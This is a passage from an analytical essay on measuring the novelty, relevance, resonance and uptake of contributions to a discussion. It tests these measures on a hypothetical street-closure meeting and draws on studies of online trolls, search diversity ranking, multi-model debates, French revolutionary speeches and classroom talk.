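Cheng and colleagues found some support for this worry. Moderators deleted a growing share of the banned users' posts over time, and the increase remained after controlling for the posts' quality. Users were also more likely to behave badly later if moderators had deleted their early posts too readily. But many of the banned users also wrote worse posts over time. Paid raters, who saw only the text of CNN posts, gave the banned users' early posts an average of 3.0 out of 5 for appropriateness and their last ones 2.3.

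A distance score may also single out newcomers. Cheng and colleagues note from earlier research that members of an online community tend to pick up its jargon and conventions. A newcomer who hasn't yet done so should look distant for that reason alone. The study of conspiracy forums described earlier relied on this idea in scoring newcomers against the language of core users. Newness is unlikely to explain much of the gap for banned users, because their matched counterparts had written a similar number of posts.

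Dialect should have a similar effect on any score that compares words. "Them shops'll be skint" and "the shops will lose money" have only "shops" in common, so a resident who spoke the first way could earn a bonus for repeating what a neighbour had said the second way. If the moderator also treated distance as a warning sign of trolling, it would flag the same resident for their dialect. Embeddings should reduce the problem if their training text included enough of the dialect.

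### Trolls who stay on the topic

Cheng and colleagues interpret the lower similarity as a sign that banned users made less effort to fit in or stay on topic. That is plausible, but word overlap is only indirect evidence of topic. Their examples of what banned users wrote include attempts to derail a discussion, which probably lower the overlap. The examples also include baiting other users and provoking political arguments, which a person can do using the same words as everyone else.

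The two match poorly in the comments from the street meeting. Suppose the previous post was "The street would be safer without cars." The table gives each new comment's cosine similarity to that post, based on simple word counts. The first row is a new comment that a resident posts to goad the neighbours who have just described the cyclists' accident.

| Comment | Similarity to the previous post |
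|---|---|
| "The street would be safer without cyclists." | 0.86 |
| The shops' takings in May | 0.28 |
| The false claim that almost every customer drives | 0.21 |
| The library's Saturday hours | 0.13 |
| The two cyclists hit at the crossing | 0.12 |
| The insult to parents | 0.11 |
| Random words | 0.00 |

The random words are the most distant, as in the experiments with random nouns. The insult to parents comes next, so a provocation would earn more than the May figures. But the remark about cyclists is also trolling, and it would earn almost nothing because it copies six of the previous post's seven words. The helpful detail about the accident scores almost the same as the library complaint. With comments this short, the scores depend heavily on how often "the" appears. Averaging over hundreds of posts by the same person, as Cheng and colleagues did, smooths out such chance differences,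 but a bonus for a single comment would still reflect them.

The evidence against scoring by distance is therefore strongest for noise. Random nouns outscored most people and models on the word task, and people told to answer at random moved furthest from the prompt, although neither experiment used a live discussion. For off-topic posts, the evidence from real discussions is only suggestive, because the study of banned users did not directly check the topic of each post. Trolls who change the subject or shock people with unfamiliar language would tend to gain from a distance bonus, while those who twist their neighbours' own words would not. A rule against off-topic posts would remove the library complaint but not the remark about cyclists.

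## Requiring relevance as well as novelty

Excluding off-topic posts requires a second score. Suppose each contribution gets one score for novelty and another for relevance to the question under discussion. The moderator pays a single bonus, so the designer needs a rule that combines the two scores into one.

### Four rules compared

Let n be novelty and r relevance, both between 0 and 1. The usual rules are:

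- a weighted sum, λr + (1 − λ)n, where λ is the weight on relevance
- the product, r × n
- the minimum, which is whichever of the two scores is lower
- a threshold, which a contribution's relevance must reach before its novelty counts

Comparing them requires one more comment from the street meeting. A resident points out that drivers cut through the shopping street only because the lights on the ring road take so long to change. This dissent reframes the question, since quicker lights might make the closure unnecessary. It would probably get a low relevance score because it concerns another road. The scores in the table are hypothetical, and a dash means the comment fails the threshold.

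| Comment | Novelty | Relevance | Equal-weight sum | Product | Minimum | Threshold of 0.5 | Threshold of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shops' takings in May | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| The library's Saturday hours | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.525 | 0.095 | 0.10 | – | – |
| The insult to parents | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| The ring road | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.35 | – | 0.85 |
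| Repetition | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.525 | 0.095 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The equal-weight sum ties the library complaint with the repetition, because each has one very high score that offsets a very low one. No weight puts the May figures or the ring road first. The library complaint comes first when λ is below about 0.26, the repetition when λ is above 0.8, and the insult when λ is in between.

The product and the minimum rank the complaint and the repetition last, but they also penalize the ring road reframing. It scores 86% as high as the May figures under the sum, but only about 60% as high under the product and the minimum. A threshold of 0.5 excludes it. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 ranks it first, but the designer would have to know in advance how low a useful reframing might score.

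The insult is as relevant as the May figures and more novel, so it scores higher under any rule that gives higher scores for novelty at equal relevance. Relevance doesn't measure truth either. The false claim that almost every customer drives is as relevant as the May figures and about as novel.

Residents could also pad their comments. If the library complaint began "Before we decide whether to close the street to cars", its relevance might rise to 0.5 while its novelty fell to 0.8. It would then score 0.5 under the minimum rule, higher than the ring road comment.

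### Maximal marginal relevance

The weighted sum has a long history in search engines. Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, wanted to stop lists of search results from repeating themselves. Their method, maximal marginal relevance (MMR), builds the list one document at a time. At each step it adds the document D with the highest value of

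λ Sim(D, Q) − (1 − λ) max Sim(D, D_j).

Q is the user's query, the D_j are the documents already on the list, and Sim is a measure of similarity. The last part of the formula is the similarity to the nearest document on the list, so subtracting it from 1 gives the nearest-neighbour novelty score, n. Substituting n gives λr + (1 − λ)n − (1 − λ). This is the weighted sum minus a constant, so it ranks documents in the same order.

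Before MMR reorders the documents, the search engine discards every one below a relevance threshold. The plain sum lacks this protection, and copying the MMR formula without the threshold would admit the library complaint again.

Carbonell and Goldstein suggest starting a search with λ at about 0.3 to get an overview, then raising it to about 0.7 to concentrate on the most important parts. A moderator could similarly give novelty more weight early in a meeting and relevance more weight as the vote approaches.

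Their evidence was modest. In a pilot study, four of five undergraduates chose MMR over ordinary ranking for a search task. In summaries of single news articles, the share of relevant sentences didn't differ significantly between λ values of 1, 0.7 and 0.3, so reducing repetition didn't make the summaries much less relevant. But the journalists who wrote those articles weren't competing for a novelty bonus, so the result may not hold for contributors who are.

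### Conversational information gain

Chen and colleagues ran the most detailed test of combining novelty with relevance on real discussions. They define conversational information gain as how far a remark advances the group's shared understanding of the topic, given what the group already knows. Raters score it from 1, for a remark that adds nothing, to 4, for one that reframes the discussion or introduces a new idea. They use similar scales for three aspects of the gain: novelty, relevance and implication scope, which is how far a remark's implications reach beyond the immediate case.

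Their system keeps a memory of the claims made so far and, like the claim-based methods described earlier, checks each new claim for entailment and contradiction. It drops hedges, so "I feel that maybe the shops would suffer" would become "the shops would suffer", and it compares a claim only with the most similar ones in the memory. There are three possible results:

- **Add:** the claim has no close logical link to anything the same speaker has claimed before.
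- **Update:** the claim contradicts one of the speaker's earlier claims or makes it more specific.
- **None:** the claim repeats or weakens something the speaker has already claimed.

A new claim can count as an update or a "none" only in relation to the same speaker's earlier claims. If it relates only to another speaker's claim, it counts as an addition, which keeps disagreements between speakers on record. If twenty residents each said that the street would be safer without cars, the memory would therefore gain twenty entries. The number of memory changes shows how much speakers add to their own records, not how much is new to the group.

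Chen and colleagues chose four segments from each of ten televised debates and ten community discussions about the future of Durham, 80 in all. The segments averaged about eleven remarks. One set of raters gave each remark an overall score, and another scored the three aspects. All the raters saw the topic, a summary of the earlier discussion and the three preceding remarks.

The raters agreed moderately well. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, was 0.59 for the overall score in the debates and 0.57 in the community discussions. It was 0.51 and 0.58 for novelty, and 0.67 and 0.57 for relevance. Agreement would probably have been somewhat lower if Chen and colleagues had not dropped 10 of their 88 raters for agreeing too little with the others.

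To find out which aspects mattered, they predicted the overall scores from remark length and the aspect scores. They compared the predictions using the Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit that penalises extra variables and is lower for better models. In the debates, leaving out novelty raised the criterion by 22 points and leaving out relevance raised it by only 4. In the community discussions, the increases were 18 points for novelty and 37 for relevance. Scope made almost no difference in either setting. Relevance probably mattered less in the debates because speakers in a formal debate rarely stray from the motion, so relevance varies less. A street meeting is more like the community discussions.

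Chen and colleagues also tested several rules for combining the three aspects. GPT-5 scored each claim in a remark on every aspect, and a formula pooled the scores across claims and then combined them across aspects. Taking the lowest aspect score predicted people's overall scores best by a large margin, with an average error as low as 0.58 points. Rules that favoured the highest aspect did worst. This suggests that people judge a remark by its weakest aspect.

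The minimum may succeed partly for the simpler reason that it is lower than the average by construction. In one session that a member of the team rated in full, the overall scores averaged 1.88, while novelty averaged 2.02, scope 2.29 and relevance 3.04. The mean of the three aspects is 2.45, so an averaging rule would score remarks more than half a point too high, even if it ranked them perfectly. A moderator who only needed to rank comments could correct a constant error like this by subtracting it.

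Averaging across claims before taking the minimum of novelty and relevance also creates a loophole. Suppose a resident says, "The street would be safer without cars, and the library has cut its Saturday hours." The first claim might score 1 for novelty and 4 for relevance, and the second 4 for novelty and 1 for relevance. The best-performing method averages the top two scores for each aspect and takes the lower average. Both averages are 2.5, so the contribution scores 2.5. Taking the minimum within each claim first would give 1. The score should require the same claim to be both new and relevant.

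The claim memory itself did only slightly better than much simpler measures. The table gives correlations with people's overall scores.

| Measure | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Memory changes, counted only in relevant remarks | 0.726 |
| All memory changes | 0.720 |
| Number of claims | 0.713 |
| Memory changes, counted only in novel remarks | 0.703 |
| Length | 0.697 |
| Summed surprisal | 0.678 |

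A remark counted as relevant if GPT-5 rated its relevance above 2. This requirement raised the correlation by only 0.006. The best measure accounts for about 53% of the variation in people's scores, while length alone accounts for 49%. Longer remarks contain more claims, so a resident rewarded for memory changes would do well just by talking longer.

Direct ratings by GPT-5 look more promising. Their average error on the overall score was 0.46 points for the debates and 0.52 for the community discussions. A single human rater's average error, measured against the average of the other raters, was 0.66 and 0.63.

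These results don't test resistance to trolls, because every discussion had a moderator, Chen and colleagues left out highly sensitive and recently polarising topics, and nobody in the recordings was speaking to earn a bonus. Bare denials also get no credit under the rating guide. One of its examples of the lowest overall score is a speaker who says only that the other side is wrong about guns reducing crime. "The street would not be safer without cars" would presumably score 1 as well, although it might prompt the majority to give its reasons.

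### A threshold that every model passed

Nakajima and colleagues used a threshold to repair the test of naming unrelated nouns, on which random words had outscored every family of models. In their Conditional Divergent Association Task, a model gets a cue word and must list ten nouns that differ from each other as much as possible but still relate to the cue. Novelty is the average distance between the listed words, as before. Relevance, which they call appropriateness, is

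100 × (1 + cos(e_c, e_w)),

averaged over the first seven valid words, where e_c and e_w are the embeddings of the cue and the listed word.

For the cue "unity", one model's list of associated words included "harmony" and "coalition" but also "fragmentation" and "separation". A relevance test based on association can therefore admit opposites, which may help protect dissent.

A model passed if its average relevance across 539 cues was significantly higher than that of random nouns (p < 0.001). All 15 models passed at every temperature tested, so the ranking depended only on novelty. Smaller models generally ranked higher because the larger ones stayed closer to the cue and so scored lower on novelty.

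The threshold was easy to pass because it applied to each model's average rather than to each answer. With more than 500 lists to compare, even a small difference from random nouns is statistically significant. Judging by Nakajima and colleagues' effect sizes, a program could copy the top model's answers for one cue in five, draw random nouns for the rest and still pass comfortably. It would outrank the top model because random nouns are further apart than the model's answers. Similarly, a resident judged by average relevance could make some sensible comments first and then be allowed to post gibberish.

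A bonus for individual comments needs a relevance threshold that applies to each comment, and Nakajima and colleagues call the minimum level of relevance an open question. They suggest that a person or a language model could check answers that fall outside the confidence interval for random answers. They also plot novelty against relevance instead of combining the two into one score, which shows whether two models with similar novelty differ in relevance.

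### Finding sentences that are relevant and new

Search researchers faced the problem of individual thresholds twenty years ago. TREC is a series of evaluations in which the US standards agency NIST compares search systems, and from 2002 to 2004 it included a track on novelty. Soboroff and Harman (2005) describe the results in *Novelty Detection*. Each system received a set of news articles about a topic, in a fixed order, and had to return the sentences that were both relevant and new. The guidelines for the final year (TREC, 2004) also allowed irrelevant articles in the sets.

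Four tasks separated the two requirements. In the first, systems had to find the relevant and new sentences without help. In the second, they received all the relevant sentences and only had to pick out the new ones. In the third, they received the correct answers for the first five articles. In the fourth, they received all the relevant sentences, plus the new ones from the first five articles.

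Most groups measured relevance as similarity to the topic and novelty as dissimilarity to earlier sentences. On the first task in 2004, the systems marked an average of 49.5% of sentences as relevant, while the human assessor marked 19.2%. The systems marked 41% as both relevant and new, while the assessor marked 8.4%.

One topic, the arrest in London of the former Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet, shows why. Words such as "Chile" and "torture" appeared in nearly every sentence, but very few sentences discussed the arrest. Similarly, almost anything a resident says at the street meeting, even an insult, will mention streets or cars.

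Identifying new sentences was no easier. Even when systems were given the relevant sentences, most marked nearly all of them as new and did only slightly better than a rule that marked every one.

Current language models understand sentences far better than those systems did, but they can't remove disagreement between people about what is relevant. In 2004 a second assessor typically chose only 60% of the sentences that the first had marked as relevant. The figure was 68% for topics about events and 50% for opinions on controversial subjects, which are closer to what people say in a meeting. Opinions were also harder for the systems, because it was difficult to decide which were relevant rather than which were new. All but one system did worse on opinions than on events when they had to find the relevant sentences themselves, but many did as well or better on opinions when they were given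 those sentences.

### Pruning answers in model debates

Debates among language models allow a more direct test, because the questions have correct answers. In the usual format, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again. In *Multi-LLM Debate* (2024), Estornell and Liu proposed filtering the answers between rounds. They describe each answer z by the distribution D(z) of underlying ideas that a reader would infer from it, and the question x by D(x).

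Diversity pruning keeps the k answers that differ most from each other, by maximising

Σ KL(D(z_i), D(z_j)) over all pairs.

Quality pruning keeps the k answers closest to the question, by minimising

Σ KL(D(x), D(z_i)).

Nobody can calculate these divergences directly, so the experiments used distances between embeddings. "Quality" here means similarity to the question, a measure of relevance. In a third step, a language model lists the errors in each surviving answer and corrects them.

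Estornell and Liu got the best results by pruning for quality, then pruning for diversity, then correcting errors. They tested groups of six copies of the same model over ten rounds, using four models and four sets of questions. The table averages their published accuracies over all 16 combinations.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One model answering alone | 53.8% |
| Ordinary debate | 58.9% |
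| Debate with diversity pruning only | 56.2% |
| Debate with quality pruning only | 57.3% |
| Debate with error correction only | 60.9% |
| Debate with all three | 62.5% |

Diversity pruning alone did worse than ordinary debate in 13 of the 16 combinations, as we would expect if it keeps bad answers because they are unusual. But quality pruning alone also did worse in 12. Similarity to the question doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, since both use its vocabulary. Error correction alone produced more than half of the full method's gain over ordinary debate. The published comparison doesn't test both kinds of pruning without error correction, so we can't tell from it whether relevance and diversity are enough together.

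Diversity pruning did reduce conformity. Models that read eleven answers were more likely to repeat an answer the more often it appeared, and cutting the eleven to a diverse five weakened this effect. A group can therefore become less conformist without becoming more accurate.

Ordinary debate is also a weak baseline. *Multi-LLM-Agents Debate* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested five debate methods on nine benchmarks and found that none consistently beat simpler single-model strategies, even with more computing power. Later pruning methods have done better. The gains from Nguyen and colleagues' disagreement filter grew with the number of agents. *Beyond Solo and Consistency* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its pruning method is the first form of debate to fully outperform consistency methods, which sample many answers and look for agreement among them, with the same amount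 of computation. Careful selection can thus make debate worthwhile, at least among agents that are all trying to answer correctly.

### Who decides what is relevant

All these methods need something to compare a contribution with. Search engines use the query, and the debate experiments use the question. A meeting may have no agreed question, so a designer might be tempted to measure relevance by similarity to what the group has already discussed.

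Measuring relevance as closeness to the earlier comments would undo much of the purpose of the novelty bonus. Novelty is distance from those same comments, so r = 1 − n. An equal-weight sum then gives every contribution 0.5, and weighting relevance more heavily gives exact repetition the highest score. The product and the minimum both peak at a novelty of 0.5 and fall beyond it. A relevance threshold of 0.5 excludes everything with a novelty above 0.5, including the May figures, which have a novelty of 0.6.

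A less obvious version could easily occur if the moderator infers the topic from a summary of the discussion so far. If the residents have talked mostly about accidents, the topic becomes "making the street safer", and the shops' takings look like a side issue. The majority would then have decided which disagreements count as relevant just by speaking first and most often.

Rating guides can have a similar bias. The guide that Chen and colleagues gave their raters uses a counterpoint as an example of relevance level 3, "substantially related but not central". Under the minimum rule, such a comment could not score 4 overall. Level 2 is for remarks whose link to the topic the listener has to work out, like the comment about the ring road. The guide's highest overall score is for remarks that reframe the discussion, but the minimum rule would cap many of those at 2.

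Relevance judgments depend a lot on who makes them. In TREC's first year, most of the assessors hadn't written the topics or chosen the articles, and they typically marked only 2% of sentences as relevant. The next year they wrote their own topics, and the figure rose to 39%. NIST had also changed the instructions and the articles, so the change of judges accounts for only part of the rise, but Soboroff and Harman call the original arrangement a major problem.

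The residents could reduce the bias by agreeing on the question before the discussion starts, with opponents of the closure helping to word it. "Should we close the street to cars?" makes the May figures relevant, whereas "How can we make the street safer?" may not. The moderator could also let anyone whose comment fails the threshold explain its connection to the question. The resident who mentioned the ring road could do so in a sentence. The one who complained about the library would have to show a connection, such as a council plan to pay for the barriers by cutting the library's hours.

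## Counting what the group later takes up

A designer can wait to see what the group does with a comment instead of judging its relevance in advance. Uptake is the extent to which later contributions use or continue an earlier one. A comment that later speakers continue presumably gave them something to talk about, while one they ignore may have been noise.

### Transience and resonance

The best-known measure of this kind extends the novelty score based on topic mixtures. Transience is how far a contribution departs from what people say after it. Barron and colleagues calculate it in the same way as novelty, but compare the contribution with the next w contributions instead of the last w:

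T_w(j) = (1/w) Σ KL(s_j | s_(j+d)), with d running from 1 to w.

Resonance is novelty minus transience:

R_w(j) = N_w(j) − T_w(j).

Resonance is high when a contribution differs from what came before and the group follows it. If the other speakers ignore an interjection and return to their subject, the interjection is as far from what follows as from what came before. Subtracting one distance from the other then gives a resonance close to zero, however strange the interjection was.

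The cancellation works because both halves of the formula score the same contribution, which isn't true of every later version. In their study of stories written by museum visitors and an AI model, Fundal and colleagues define novelty as the surprisal of a turn given the story so far, but transience as the surprisal of the *next* text given that turn. Suppose random words average 13.3 bits each and the sensible comment after them averages 6. The random words then have a resonance of 7.3 bits a word, although everyone ignored them. If the comment about the shops' takings in May averages 6 bits a word and makes the next comment easier to predict, so that it averages 5, the resonance of the May comment is only 1 bit a word.

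Fundal and Bizzoni's correction subtracts the surprisal a text would have without any context, which brings the score for ignored noise back to roughly zero. Random words then have a novelty of about zero, and their transience is also about zero because they don't help to predict the next turn.

### When a change of subject succeeds

Suppose the comments before each new one have the usual mixture of 70% safety, 20% shop trade and 10% anything else, and the comments after it have the same mixture unless the group takes the new one up. If the group takes up the May figures, the later comments shift to 40% safety, 50% shop trade and 10% anything else. If it takes up the complaint about library hours, they shift to 30% safety, 10% shop trade and 60% anything else. All scores are in bits.

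| Comment | What the group does | Novelty | Transience | Resonance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shops' takings in May | Ignores it | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| The shops' takings in May | Discusses trade | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.76 |
| The library's Saturday hours | Ignores it | 2.56 | 2.56 | 0 |
| The library's Saturday hours | Discusses the library | 2.56 | 0.35 | 2.22 |

A successful derailment scores nearly three times as high as a successful dissent. The May figures can't match the derailment's score, because transience can't be negative and so a comment's resonance can't exceed its novelty. They would score 0.90 even if every later comment matched their mixture exactly. The complaint scores as much by raising the share of other subjects from 10% to about 18% as the May figures do by raising the share of trade from 20% to 50%. Jensen–Shannon divergence narrows the gap only slightly, with 0.44 bits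 for the derailment and 0.18 for the dissent.

Ignored noise scores zero, but it changes the scores of the comments around it. With a window of seven, a resident who repeats the safety argument just after the library complaint gets a novelty of 0.39 bits, because the complaint is one of the seven comments used for comparison. If the talk stays on safety, the repetition's transience is zero, so it keeps all 0.39 bits, half the reward for the successful dissent. Residents could therefore raise their scores by posting something irrelevant and then repeating what everyone already thinks.

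The resonance scores of a whole discussion add up to zero, apart from effects at its beginning and end, because the Jensen–Shannon distance between two comments counts as transience for the earlier one and as novelty for the later one. A meeting where people keep bringing useful facts therefore has the same total as one where nobody does. A moderator paid by the group's total resonance would gain nothing by protecting dissent, so the designer would have to pay for high individual scores instead.

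### Speeches in the French Revolution's first parliament

Barron and colleagues developed the measure to study the National Constituent Assembly, which sat from July 1789 to September 1791. They used 44,913 speeches by about a thousand speakers, removed very common words and fitted a model with 100 topics. They then calculated novelty, transience and resonance for each speech.

Speeches with higher novelty tended to have higher resonance. Barron and colleagues call this an innovation bias and find it on time scales of up to about a day. Many speeches departed from the trend. Many in the top quarter for novelty were also in the bottom quarter for transience, meaning that the Assembly carried on with what those speeches had introduced.

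Part of the link between novelty and resonance is arithmetic, because resonance is novelty minus transience. If novelty and transience have equal variance and a correlation of ρ, a straight line fitted to resonance against novelty has a slope of 1 − ρ. This slope is positive unless the correlation is perfect, so it would be positive even if the speeches were shuffled at random. A positive slope alone therefore doesn't show that the Assembly welcomed new ideas.

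Slopes from other studies differ widely, partly for the same reason. Nielbo and colleagues found an average of 0.56 in four Danish newspapers before the pandemic. Fundal and colleagues found 0.97 for museum visitors and 0.84 for the AI model, but their transience depends on a different text from their novelty, so a slope near one could be expected even if nobody took anything up. *Innovation and Word Usage Patterns in Machine Learning* (Borges and Cajueiro, 2023) found a slope close to zero. It compared each paper's abstract with all the abstracts from the 12 months before and after it. Averaging over so many papers probably makes both scores depend mostly on how unusual the paper is, which pushes ρ towards one.

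Comparisons between speakers are more informative. The table gives averages, measured in standard deviations from the average speech, using a window of 36 speeches, or about half a day. The last column shows how far each resonance score is above or below the trend for speeches of the same novelty.

| Speaker | Novelty | Resonance | Resonance relative to trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jérôme Pétion | 0.10 | 0.28 | +0.25 |
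| Maximilien Robespierre | 0.11 | 0.18 | +0.14 |
| Jean-Siffrein Maury | −0.46 | 0.07 | +0.20 |
| Jacques de Cazalès | −0.44 | 0.08 | +0.21 |
| Left wing | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Right wing | −0.32 | 0.03 | +0.10 |
| Committees introducing an item | 1.31 | 0.12 | −0.27 |

The radicals Pétion and Robespierre introduced somewhat more new material than average, and the Assembly followed them more than it followed other equally novel speakers. The conservatives Maury and Cazalès stayed close to what others had been saying, but their speeches also resembled what came next. Their resonance was only slightly above average, though clearly higher than the trend predicts for speakers with so little novelty.

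Maury and Cazalès resisted the Assembly's direction, so in one sense they were the dissenters. A novelty bonus would have given them very little, because they objected in familiar language. A resonance bonus would have rewarded the right wing about as much as the left. That is fairer to dissenters like them, but it would also reward a resident who agreed with everyone at the street meeting and kept the conversation on safety.

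### Proposals accepted without debate

The committee items show a more serious fault. The Assembly's committees worked in private and brought draft laws to the floor. Their new items had very high novelty because each one changed the subject, but their resonance was 0.12, well below the 0.39 that the general trend would have predicted.

Barron and colleagues found that the committees' role changed most sharply in late 1790, with 31 October as the most common estimate of the date. Before then, new committee items had about as much resonance as other speeches of similar novelty. Afterwards, many very novel items had unusually little resonance. When they read these speeches, they found that the Assembly was increasingly accepting committee proposals with little discussion.

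In a sample of items that the record marks as "passed without debate", novelty averaged 1.57 standard deviations above the mean and resonance only 0.14. Resonance was low because the parliament adopted these proposals and then turned to other business.

Individual experts show a similar pattern. Théodore Vernier, whom deputies consulted on finance, and Armand-Gaston Camus, a specialist in church law, both had high novelty and low resonance. Barron and colleagues suggest that such speeches either made no impression or, more probably, settled a question so thoroughly that nothing was left to say.

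Suppose a resident at the street meeting points out that the law requires three months' notice before a closure. The others write it down, change the planned date and return to discussing the school crossing. In the three-topic model, this comment falls mostly under "anything else", like the library complaint, so its novelty is 2.56 bits and its resonance is zero. A fact that changed the decision therefore gets the same score as a complaint that everyone ignored. The comment would have scored higher if the group had argued longer about whether the resident was right.

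Barron and colleagues state that their method tracks how subjects and ways of speaking spread, rather than agreement. Deputies might take up a speaker's subject only to reject their position. This is partly an advantage, since a dissenter can score well without persuading anyone. But the false claim that almost every customer drives would also score well if the residents spent ten minutes correcting it, and so would an insult that started a quarrel about parenting.

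### Allies, status and outside events

Residents who want a high score can get friends to repeat their points. Suppose someone complains about the library, three friends add similar complaints within the next seven comments, and the other four speakers ignore the subject. The first complaint's transience falls by three sevenths, which gives it a resonance of 1.10 bits. That is higher than the score for the May figures, even in the case where they led the whole group to talk about trade. Counting each follower only once wouldn't help, because each friend spoke only once. Discounting friends' replies might help, but it could also lower the scores of a sincere minority whose members support one another.

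Even without collusion, people may take up a remark from the head teacher that they would have ignored from a newcomer. Barron and colleagues note that a speaker's prestige, voice and manner could each have this effect. In *Locating the Leading Edge of Cultural Change*, Griebel, Cohen and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence from published writing. They calculated resonance for more than 80,000 articles in literary studies and economics and about 9,000 works of fiction, and checked whether it was related to the writers' prominence and age.

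Frequently cited writers and younger writers both tended to be ahead of their time, although in the articles on literature the younger writers had fewer citations. The best methods accounted for between 7% and 10% of the variation in prominence. Prominent writers may have better ideas, or others may copy them because they are prominent, and resonance can't separate the two explanations. Griebel and colleagues therefore renamed resonance "precocity", to avoid implying that a text caused what came after it.

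Precocity can also mean that a writer joined a trend early. Similarly, a speaker in a meeting can get credit for a shift caused by outside news. Suppose that just after the resident mentions the May figures, everyone gets a phone alert that gas works will close the street again next week. The talk turns to trade, and the resident scores 0.76 bits for a change that would have happened anyway.

Nielbo and colleagues observed such a shift in Danish newspapers early in the pandemic. Novelty fell as the virus crowded out other subjects. Resonance rose because each front page resembled the ones that followed. At *Politiken*, the slope between novelty and resonance, which is usually positive, became slightly negative.

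Researchers can control for some of this. Barron and colleagues compared speeches with others from the same day and allowed for each speech's position in its debate, and their main results held. A single meeting offers no such comparison, but if the council split the residents among several tables, it could check whether residents also began discussing trade at tables where nobody had mentioned the May figures.

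### Chance and delay

Ignored noise scores zero on average, but individual scores vary, especially for comments furthest from the group's main subject. Suppose that, for reasons unrelated to the library complaint, other subjects took up 5% of the talk before it and 10% afterwards, while safety's share fell from 75% to 70%. The complaint's resonance is then 0.90 bits, although nobody took it up. The same drift gives the ignored May figures only 0.08 bits. So a small change in how often people wander off the main subject can produce a large score for a comment far from it.

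An average of zero therefore offers little protection if the moderator pays only for high scores. If the scores of ignored noise follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 bits, about 6 of every 100 noise items will beat the successful dissent's score of 0.76 bits by luck. If the bonus attracts 400 noise items, about 26 will. The moderator could deduct negative scores from people's earnings, so that noise earned nothing on average. But a resident who made a sound point just before somebody else changed the subject would then lose money.

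Resonance scores also come late, because with a window of seven the moderator has to wait for seven more comments. Barron and colleagues' longest window covered about three months of debate, and Griebel and colleagues compared most texts with the 20 years on either side. A longer window gives a slow idea time to spread, but it also includes more unrelated events. If a meeting has 60 comments and the window is 20, the last 20 comments never get a full score. These are the closest to the vote, when a missing fact may matter most and the group has the least time to discuss it.

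The moderator also cannot use the score when deciding whether to pass a comment on to the group, because the group has not yet had a chance to take it up. The moderator's choices can affect the score too. If it steers the conversation away from an objection to keep the peace, the group does not take the objection up, and the low resonance then seems to confirm that the moderator was right.

### Replies that build on a comment

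Topic mixtures can't show whether later speakers are responding to a comment or just discussing the same subject. An alternative is to look for replies that build on the comment.

A simple way to measure uptake is to label each remark by its function and check whether a suitable response follows. *DeliChess* counts a remark as taken up if a different speaker gives a fitting response within the next three remarks. For example, a proposal to explore an option counts if someone evaluates or criticises it, and a request for reasons counts if someone gives them. The study describes these pairs as sequences in time and doesn't claim that one remark caused the next. A single response can count for several earlier remarks, so a speaker may get credit for a reply meant for someone else's nearby remark.

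In *Measuring Conversational Uptake*, Demszky, Liu and colleagues (2021) instead test whether a reply depends on what came before it. They studied teachers' replies to pupils in mathematics lessons. A reply probably builds on the pupil's remark if it is easy to tell from one drawn at random from other exchanges, but it can't if nobody could tell the two apart.

Demszky and colleagues trained a language model to make this distinction using about 259,000 pairs of remarks and replies, each with three random replies as decoys. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the actual reply t being genuine, and p′ the probability it gives to a random reply. In bits, the uptake score is

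U = 1 + ½ [log₂ p + average of log₂(1 − p′)].

(The published formula has the opposite sign before the bracket, which seems to be a mistake, since the score would then fall as the actual reply became easier to recognise.) If the model does no better than chance, both probabilities are 0.5 and the score is zero. If it gives the actual reply a probability of 0.9 and each random one 0.1, the score is 0.85.

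To test the measure, raters with experience of teaching mathematics or rating lessons judged 2,246 exchanges, with three raters for each. They first checked whether both remarks were about mathematics, which excluded requests to go to the bathroom, and then rated uptake as low, middle or high. The model's scores correlated with their ratings at 0.54. The share of the pupil's words that the teacher repeated correlated almost as well, at 0.52, while comparing the sentences' embeddings with Sentence-BERT gave 0.39.

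The word count's strong performance is worrying for anyone who plans to reward uptake, because an ally can easily repeat a friend's words. The model was better than the word count at recognising answers, rephrasings and short acknowledgements, so a remark could earn credit from a simple "OK, three months, then". But both measures missed one of the clearest cases of acceptance. A pupil said that the teacher had written a one instead of a two, and the teacher agreed, thanked the pupil and went on with the lesson. The raters put this exchange in the top quarter for uptake, but it scored in the bottom quarter on both measures, so the correction got little credit, like the committee items that passed without debate.

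Uptake in classrooms is associated with better teaching. Demszky and colleagues found small positive links between their measure of uptake and ratings of lessons or tutoring in three datasets. Among online tutors, the measure was also related to students' satisfaction, whereas repeating students' words was not. *The NCTE Transcripts* (2022) reports a correlation of 0.12 between teachers' uptake and their "value-added" scores, which estimate how much a teacher improves pupils' test results. Good teachers probably do many other things well, so these links don't show how much uptake itself contributes.

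Measuring uptake can also change how people behave. *Automated Evaluation of Classroom Instructional Support with LLMs and BoWs* (2023) describes a later experiment by Demszky's team in an online programming course, where teachers who received feedback on their uptake then took up more of what students said. That feedback went to the listener, whereas the moderator's bonus would go to the speaker. Rewarding residents for building on other people's comments might make them listen better, or it might only make them repeat one another more.

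In the street meeting, a sympathetic reply to the library complaint would be easy to distinguish from a random comment, so the complaint would count as taken up. So would the insult about parents if it drew an angry reply. The raters' first step required both the comment and the reply to concern mathematics. Requiring both to concern the closure would exclude the library complaint, but not a provocation that mentions the road. Users banned from news sites received more replies than similar users even before the ban, and most of those replies would presumably count as genuine.

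A reply doesn't show that the person replying learned anything either. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested this on Moltbook, a social network whose roughly 2.6 million members are all AI agents. They compared each agent's own posts before and after it commented on another agent's post, to see whether they moved closer to that post. On average they didn't. The changes looked much the same when measured against random posts from the same day that the agent had not commented on, which controls for events affecting everyone at once.

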